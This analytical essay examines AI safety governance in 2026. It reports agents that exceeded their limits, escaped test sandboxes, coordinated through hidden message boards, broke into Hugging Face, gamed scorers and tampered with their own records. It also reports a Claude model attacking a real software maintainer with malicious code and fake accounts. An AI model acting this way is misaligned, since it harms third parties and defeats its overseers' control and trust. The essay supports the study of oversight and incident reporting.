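The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a wider range of practices. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts graded each company in the areas they knew about, deciding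 for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where A is 4, C is 2 and F is 0.

The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition allows a comparison for seven of the nine companies:

| Company | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
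| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | – | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | F |

The grades for safety frameworks went up at all four companies that the institute accuses of weakening their pause commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade rose from C to B−. The grades most likely rose because a pause commitment is only one part of a framework, and the reviewers gave credit for clearer definitions, wider coverage and better internal oversight. A framework's average grade can therefore improve even if its pause commitment, the part that matters most in an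 emergency, gets weaker.

Part of the rise may also come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition used 33 indicators and six reviewers, and only four of them returned as reviewers in 2026. If one of seven reviewers marks a full grade higher than their predecessor, the average rises by 0.14. Most of the improvements in the table are between 0.02 and 0.26, so they are weak evidence of real progress. xAI's fall of 0.58 is harder to explain this way, though the company did not answer the questionnaire in 2026.

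The graders are not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework. Another, Stuart Russell, says in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes well beyond anything in the frameworks. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That is fair for ordinary business use, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no safety framework after promising one in Seoul.

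The grades depend much more on the reviewers' opinions than the finding about pauses does. Anyone can compare Anthropic's policies of May 2025 and February 2026 and see that the promise is gone, and Anthropic does not deny it.

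## How companies stopped and learned after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level if the safeguards were missing. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some training, partly because its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking, and partly because its agents had just broken into another company. A month later it stopped again. OpenAI published enough about both stops for outsiders to follow the failure from the first warning to the repair.

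### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the test on isolated computers, without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions when staff noticed that agents were not staying within such limits:

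- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to exchange notes with other agents. The team also saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

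By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and they ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how important the agents' messages were, although another team at the company had seen such messages in May. The crash that led to the pilots' reporting system had a similar cause, except that two companies were involved. United's pilots knew about a hazard that TWA's did not.

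OpenAI attributes the break-in to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their work. In some ways it was one of Perrow's system accidents. On 19 July, for instance, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind, which connected two tests in a way nobody had planned.

OpenAI staff could have dealt with several of the causes beforehand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks or trained its agents to report them and stop. It also found that agents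 had cheated increasingly often during an earlier training run, which had sometimes rewarded them for it. With three warnings in six weeks, the incident looks more like a preventable failure than an unforeseeable one, although nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular.

### The first pause

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool raised another alert. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen passwords and keys and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public a day later.

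OpenAI then had trouble switching everything off. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never meant to release. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using this model or closely related models had stopped, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which before July had covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in began. OpenAI calculated that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

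Under a new rule, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when staff wanted a reason before stopping the test.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. With a fixed supply of computers, the company could do only 83 per cent as much of that work (1 ÷ 1.2), a loss of almost nine weeks' work over a year. OpenAI may therefore lose more work to the monitoring than it did to the two-week pause. The company does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

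Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That argument is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's models did the same summer.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. A few of the agents that found the message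 board refused to help, and some objected to particular tactics.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. The motive affects the fix, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that was trying to deceive the scorer. METR also found that agents had tampered, on a small scale, with parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked, which matters to any company that relies on such records to investigate its agents.

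OpenAI was fairly generous with access. It had planned a two-day visit, but when METR complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data. It also gave METR free computing credits, and METR used about $400,000 worth.

The investigation also had important limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove any information that was not already public. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators were not asked to examine OpenAI's own response or its planned repairs, so the only account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June is OpenAI's. Perrow complained that accident investigators concentrate on operators and neglect managers, and this investigation similarly examined the agents and left OpenAI to study its own management.

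METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted a neutral investigator to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether particular training had produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thinks they might take weeks or months, which is still faster than the NTSB's aviation investigations, which usually take a year or more.

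### The second stop

On 20 September an internal research model got through a gap in OpenAI's network controls and asked an outside chatbot for help with a research question. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If this alert counted as severe, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes under the August rule, whether or not the automatic stop worked.

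OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch.

The changes that OpenAI had announced by November answer the earlier failures quite closely:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| May: a team's observation did not reach the leaders who needed it | Clearer rules on when to report a concern and which teams must respond |
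| June: on-call staff let a test continue | A pause unless staff can rule out danger within 30 minutes, and clearer rules on who can stop a run |
| July: one version of the model was still available after the shutdown | A central system that tracks every job in which a research model is running |
| September: a configuration error let a model reach the internet | No live internet access during frontier training |
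| September: the automatic stop failed | A halt within 35 seconds of an order, and an automatic halt if the control system itself fails |

The last change resembles the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind it. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September the failed automatic stop and the slow human decision took up nearly all the time, so the speed of the halt matters less than whether the order is given. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now also pauses work automatically when a model reaches the internet.

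OpenAI has set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found, among other things, ways out of reinforced virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These findings would be alarming if they came from an accident, but a company should hope that a deliberate search turns them up. OpenAI does not claim that its barriers are impossible to breach.

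A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Employees used to receive models before most of the release tests, so the first review addresses part of the problem of internal deployment. OpenAI also wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also judges its own safety case, whereas a British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator.

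### Whether OpenAI learned

This record can be read as a success. OpenAI stopped expensive work without a regulator ordering it to. It let outsiders read more than a thousand unedited transcripts and published a detailed chronology, including the embarrassing parts. Scientific American quoted an expert who thought some other companies might have been less forthcoming.

OpenAI deserves only modest credit for disclosing the break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so they might well have identified the attacker without help. OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing the sightings in May and the decision on 27 June, because both make the company look worse and probably nobody outside it would have learned of them otherwise.

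The same dates can also be read the other way. Staff saw the problem in May and did not stop it. In July they restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the August slowdown, and had another escape 17 days after the release. People had to intervene because the company's automatic stop did not work.

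The timings give some support to both sides:

| Incident | From the start of the activity to an alert | From the alert to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| June, takeover of an internal service | About 1 day | Staff did not stop the test |
| July, Hugging Face | 11 days | 5½ hours |
| September, contact with a chatbot | 15 minutes | About 2½ hours |

Detection was about a thousand times faster in September than in July. That comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's improvement, since one model contacting a chatbot is easier to recognise than hundreds of agents hiding their work. But the monitors did not cover the July tests at all, so the improvement is probably real. OpenAI improved much less at stopping incidents, and made repairs there only after the second failure.

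OpenAI seems to correct itself well after serious incidents but badly after small ones. The Hugging Face attack led to a pause, two published reports and new rules. Much the same behaviour had been seen in May, but that sighting led to no change that prevented the attack. An error-avoiding industry has to act on small signs, because it may not survive its first large failure.

OpenAI was also more open about some incidents than others. In June, an agent got round restrictions on a Medicare statistics website, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian authorities until September. It found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Outsiders discovered another case, in which agents exchanged messages through a German wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the agents continued while the site's administrator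 was deleting their pages in June. OpenAI later accepted that this was misalignment. These cases make it harder to regard the July events as a rare coincidence.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, the UK AI Security Institute began its own hacking test. It told the models which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone. It also gave them live internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the safeguards that block hacking. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* names Anthropic's Mythos as the other model.

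Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it had replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, which counts against the explanation that it took everything for a simulation. When researchers asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm without this preventing the behaviour.

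Anthropic published its own account the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is a frank description from the company that sells the model. The conduct casts some doubt on Anthropic's argument in August that its guardrails made a pause unnecessary, although those guardrails were partly switched off for the test.

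The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the test, and the replay alone isn't enough to tell how much.

Two published accounts are better than one. Because the institute had run the test, Anthropic did not control what the public learned, whereas OpenAI largely did in the METR case. Similarly, in Tasca's shipping cases, the courts uncovered what the official investigators had left out. But everyone who investigated either AI incident had played a part in it. The institute was investigating an accident in its own laboratory, where it had chosen to turn on the internet access, and OpenAI had chosen a test without its usual safeguards.

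### Whether lessons reach other companies

The institute's test began soon after OpenAI's announcement, so it is a useful check on whether organisations learn from each other's warnings. By 21 July it was public knowledge that capable agents with reduced safeguards might attack real systems to complete a test. The institute nevertheless started its test with live internet access. It may have relied on its instructions and simulated networks to contain the models, and OpenAI had not yet explained what had gone wrong. TechSpot reports that Anthropic also had to admit that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Three of the most safety-conscious bodies in the field therefore had the same kind of accident.

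On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described rivals' demands for more information. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after finishing its review. It presented at a security conference on 5 August and published the full report three weeks later.

OpenAI shared another finding from the same incident much faster. On 5 July it discovered that agents had used an unknown flaw in another company's software, and it told the maker the next day. Computer security has had customs for reporting software flaws for decades, so the staff knew whom to tell and what to send. Nobody had an equivalent procedure for reporting that agents were setting up message boards, and that observation took weeks to reach OpenAI's own leaders.

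In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies may be franker with one another if the public cannot read what they say. But outsiders cannot judge how much they share, and developers that are not members do not receive the information.

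OpenAI has begun to publish its smaller incidents as well. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting them. Employees can now propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. One of the later reports describes an internal model that put a researcher's private access token in a public place while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. People outside OpenAI were unlikely to notice, and other developers may well have agents that would do the same. These reports are the closest thing in the industry to pilots' accounts of near misses, although OpenAI decides which ones to publish.

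Aviation can also make lessons mandatory. When the FAA finds a dangerous defect in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive that requires every American operator of that type to carry out the repair. By contrast, Anthropic had no obligation to copy OpenAI's monitoring or its 30-minute rule. In October, OpenAI asked governments to help close this gap. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security requirements for the whole industry, based partly on OpenAI's own incidents. Such rules would spread the lessons and also make competitors pay for precautions that OpenAI has already paid for. That advantage is no reason to reject them, since aircraft makers gain in the same way when the FAA holds their competitors to the same standard.

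Cooperation has legal risks too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Dario Amodei's call to slow development until safeguards caught up, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Sharing accident reports is easier to defend than agreeing to sell less or build more slowly, though cautious lawyers might discourage both.

### What the reporting laws cover

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. TensorFeed notes that the law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

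The law's definition of a critical incident is narrow. In outline it covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the third category could apply. The agents had tampered with their records, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. A prosecutor could argue that this was enough to qualify, but OpenAI could answer that the agents had not made a catastrophe materially more likely. The message board that staff saw in May would almost certainly not have qualified.

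The main difference is that the pilots' system collects mistakes that did no damage. SB 53 shares some of that system's confidentiality. The public cannot obtain the reports under California's records law, and from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without identifying details. SB 53 also forbids companies to punish certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But it mainly protects employees who report their company, while the pilots' system protects pilots who report their own mistakes.

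New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the New York deadline would have been 23 July and the Californian one 4 August. OpenAI had already gone public by then. The harmful delay came between late May and 19 July, when some staff had seen the signs but leaders had not understood them. A shorter deadline would not reduce that delay if it starts only at discovery, and it could give a company a reason to put off deciding that something is an incident.

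Speed matters when other people need to protect themselves at once, as Hugging Face's customers might have. Pilots' reports are useful because analysts collect thousands of them and notice, for example, that many crews have had trouble with the same runway. Neither state is likely to receive enough reports of critical incidents to find such patterns.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might find a warning that the company never thought to report, such as the advice of 27 June. But an annual audit would have been far too slow to prevent the break-in, and staff may be less willing to admit mistakes to an auditor than to a neutral body that promises immunity. Aviation uses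 both inspections and confidential reports because each uncovers things the other misses.

Several proposed or existing rules would also miss accidents during testing. Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of certain severe events that happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the Californian and European laws, covers internal models only in some cases. Lawmakers have mostly thought about products, although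 the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents in tests and training.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to EconoTimes, the attorney general alleges at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and he wants a court to order OpenAI to adopt safeguards. If he wins, somebody outside the company will be able to make it correct a fault, a power that METR, the British institute and the White House's voluntary accord all lack.

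The lawsuit may also make companies more secretive. Competitors' lawyers will have noticed that a plaintiff could use OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" as very strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose a company knows of an incident that nobody outside has noticed. If it publishes, it has a 50 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $20 million, an expected loss of $10 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds out, and the concealment raises the cost to $60 million. The expected loss from silence is then only $6 million. Two changes would make publishing cheaper:

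- If the chance of discovery rose to 25 per cent, silence would cost $15 million.
- If the law halved the cost of incidents that companies report themselves, publishing would cost $5 million.

Outsiders such as those who found the messages on the German wiki help with the first. The second is closer to what aviation does, though people often misunderstand the arrangement. The pilots' immunity does not extend to their airlines, which injured passengers and their families can still sue. American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so an investigator's conclusions about the cause do not directly decide who pays. (They can use facts from the investigation.)

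California could therefore pursue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and still follow the aviation model. It would depart from that model if it punished a company more heavily for having reported its near misses. Other developers deciding what to publish will care a good deal about how many of the 80 alleged incidents did any damage and how many the state learned of from OpenAI.

OpenAI has so far kept discussing its incidents publicly. Two days after California sued, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which again described the September escape and the pause. But the public already knew about both, so this is weak evidence of how the company would handle an incident that only its staff had seen.

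## What a record without a catastrophe can show

As far as anyone knows, none of the AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026 killed anybody. The optimistic reading of the industry's record depends heavily on facts like this. On this reading, the industry must be basically sound because hundreds of millions of people use frontier models every week, companies have found and fixed many small faults, and there has been no catastrophe. A catastrophe here means a single event in which the failure or misuse of a frontier model kills several hundred people or more. Nobody has publicly traced such an event to a model in the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

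The argument works only if a careless industry would probably have had a catastrophe by now. Perrow thought this was untrue of chemical plants.

### Why there was only one Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of other chemical plants could have done similar damage and had been running for decades, yet there was only one Bhopal. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow does not credit this to good management. He argues that a catastrophe is hard to produce because many conditions have to coincide:

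- A large amount of toxic or explosive material escapes.
- The wind blows the right way, or something provides a spark.
- People live nearby, in houses that do not keep the gas out.
- They get no warning and do not know that the substance is dangerous.
- The plant's emergency response is inadequate.

If one of these is missing, the same leak may kill few people or none. A vapour cloud that could have destroyed a Florida suburb formed at night, when there was no traffic to ignite it. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, wrecked a chemical plant and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in and most of the townspeople were out shopping.

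After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal if the other conditions had been the same. A count of catastrophes alone would have given the American chemical industry a perfect record for those years. That all 17 were harmless is weak evidence that the next one would be. Even if each had a 16 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, enough to produce one about every seven years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 17 without one.

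Luck was only part of the protection, since companies can build plants away from towns and prepare for emergencies. Perrow also found some reassurance in the year 2000, when many computers could not handle the date. Extensive repairs had prevented most of the trouble, but the failures that did occur stayed isolated, so he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

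An AI catastrophe would probably need several conditions too: a model with a dangerous ability, safeguards that fail, a person or agent with a harmful goal, access to the necessary materials or computers, and a slow response. OpenAI's agents met some of these when they broke into Hugging Face, but their goal was a test score. The need for several conditions gives less protection here than it does for chemical plants, because an attacker looks for whatever is missing, while the wind blows towards a town only by chance. The protection also weakens as models improve. Once an open-weight model can guide a novice through making a weapon, that ability is available everywhere and nobody can withdraw it.

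### What four years can rule out

Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in *n* years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore roughly

λ = 3 / *n*

Four years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone rules out only rates above that limit. By the same method, an industry would need 300 years without a catastrophe to show that it has fewer than one a century.

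Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered observers who start out knowing nothing about a system and then see it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For them, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After four years without failure, that gives a 50 per cent chance of another four and a 29 per cent chance of another ten.

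These calculations are not forecasts, because they assume an ignorance about AI that nobody has. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on an engineering mailing list, makes a similar objection to calculations about self-driving cars. It argues that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions, and that those precautions are evidence too. The objection is fair, but it means that most of the confidence comes from the precautions rather than from the record. Littlewood and Strigini describe a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but that testers can watch for only a thousand. A thousand hours without failure would convince only people who already more or less believed that the system met the million-hour requirement.

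The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If the rate doubled every year, the four years together would carry 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times the risk of the first. Setting the four-year total to 3 gives a limit of 0.2 for the first year and 3.2 for the fifth.

| Yearly change in the rate | Upper limit for the fifth year |
|---|---|
| Halves | 0.1 catastrophes a year |
| Stays the same | 0.75 |
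| Doubles | 3.2 |

An optimist can point to better safeguards and a pessimist to more capable models, and four years without a catastrophe are compatible with both.

The record of earlier models also may not apply to a new one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has produced *n* good products in a row. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next will be good is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so after ten good models the eleventh still has an 8 per cent chance of being bad. Even this assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

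*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a favourable case for reusing old evidence. A self-driving car has driven in a city in winter without failing, and the same car will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's deliberately cautious method, 1,000 traffic situations handled safely in winter replace only about 120 in summer. A new frontier model changes the system itself, and customers soon find new uses for it. OpenAI itself has suspected successive models of reaching higher risk levels, so few assessors could be 90 per cent confident that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. Most of the four years' evidence comes from models much weaker than today's, so it should probably count for much less.

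### Waymo's record

Self-driving cars show what a better record looks like. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 per cent lower. The human figures leave out freeways. The human figure for all injury crashes includes an allowance for unreported crashes, but the figure for serious crashes does not.

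Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered its mileage.

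Even this record is weaker evidence about the rarest outcomes. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo would still have been slightly short of that total in June even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

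General AI models have nothing comparable. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories and reports that people choose to submit.

| | Waymo's cars | General AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A crash with an injury or an inflated airbag | No agreed definition of an incident |
| Reporting | Compulsory, including minor crashes | Mostly voluntary; laws cover only severe incidents |
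| Exposure | Miles driven, by city | Occasional figures for users or messages |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same places | Usually none |

Medicine has long dealt with the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a drug causes a side effect. When a drug has no recorded harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. Outsiders can seldom answer any of these questions about AI.

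The lack of usage figures is a problem for pessimists too. Waymo notes that a growing fleet can have more crashes every year while each mile gets safer, and a rise in reported AI incidents could likewise come from more use or better detection. Companies could supply some of the missing figures, but they would have to choose the right unit. Counting ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages does little to measure the danger of an agent that can break into computers. The number of hours that agents spent working with powerful tools would be more useful.

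### How careful organisations drift

A period without accidents can also make an organisation less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and called it the normalization of deviance. When people repeatedly break a safety norm and nothing bad happens, they come to regard the practice as normal. NASA's engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

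Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are predisposed to the same drift. They describe four mechanisms:

- Production pressure gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution.
- False assurance from past success treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. In AI, a model that passes its tests and causes no incident seems to vindicate both the model and the tests.
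- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from those who could act on them, without anyone hiding anything. The ordinary division of work between teams is enough.
- Erosion of independent oversight happens as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. Barkett and colleagues think this is perhaps the most advanced of the four in AI, where companies write, run and enforce their own tests.

The first three fit events at OpenAI quite well, including the May 2026 sighting of agents' messages, news of which did not reach the right leaders. "Erosion" describes AI oversight less convincingly, because there was hardly any to erode. Oversight is weak, but it has grown since 2023 as governments have started testing models and several American states have passed laws.

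Their most relevant case is the Boeing 737 MAX, because it happened in an industry that usually avoids errors. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing modified the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare, steep angles. Boeing later gave it more authority and let it act on a single sensor's reading, and each change passed an assessment. After decades of successful cooperation with Boeing, the FAA had come to rely on that relationship in place of independent checks, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

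Boeing also relied on the system's good record on a military tanker. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), it told regulators that this record was sufficient evidence, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. The MAX then carried passengers for about 17 months before the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

### What the drift argument leaves open

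Barkett and colleagues chose famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Suppose that 80 of 100 organisations drift and that four of those 80 have a disaster. A study of those four disasters would find drift in every case, even though only 5 per cent of the organisations that drifted had one. Perrow made the same complaint about investigators who never visit the plants where nothing went wrong. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined, including aviation and healthcare. That suggests the dynamics are real, but if they operate nearly everywhere, they cannot by themselves explain why some industries have so many fewer accidents than others.

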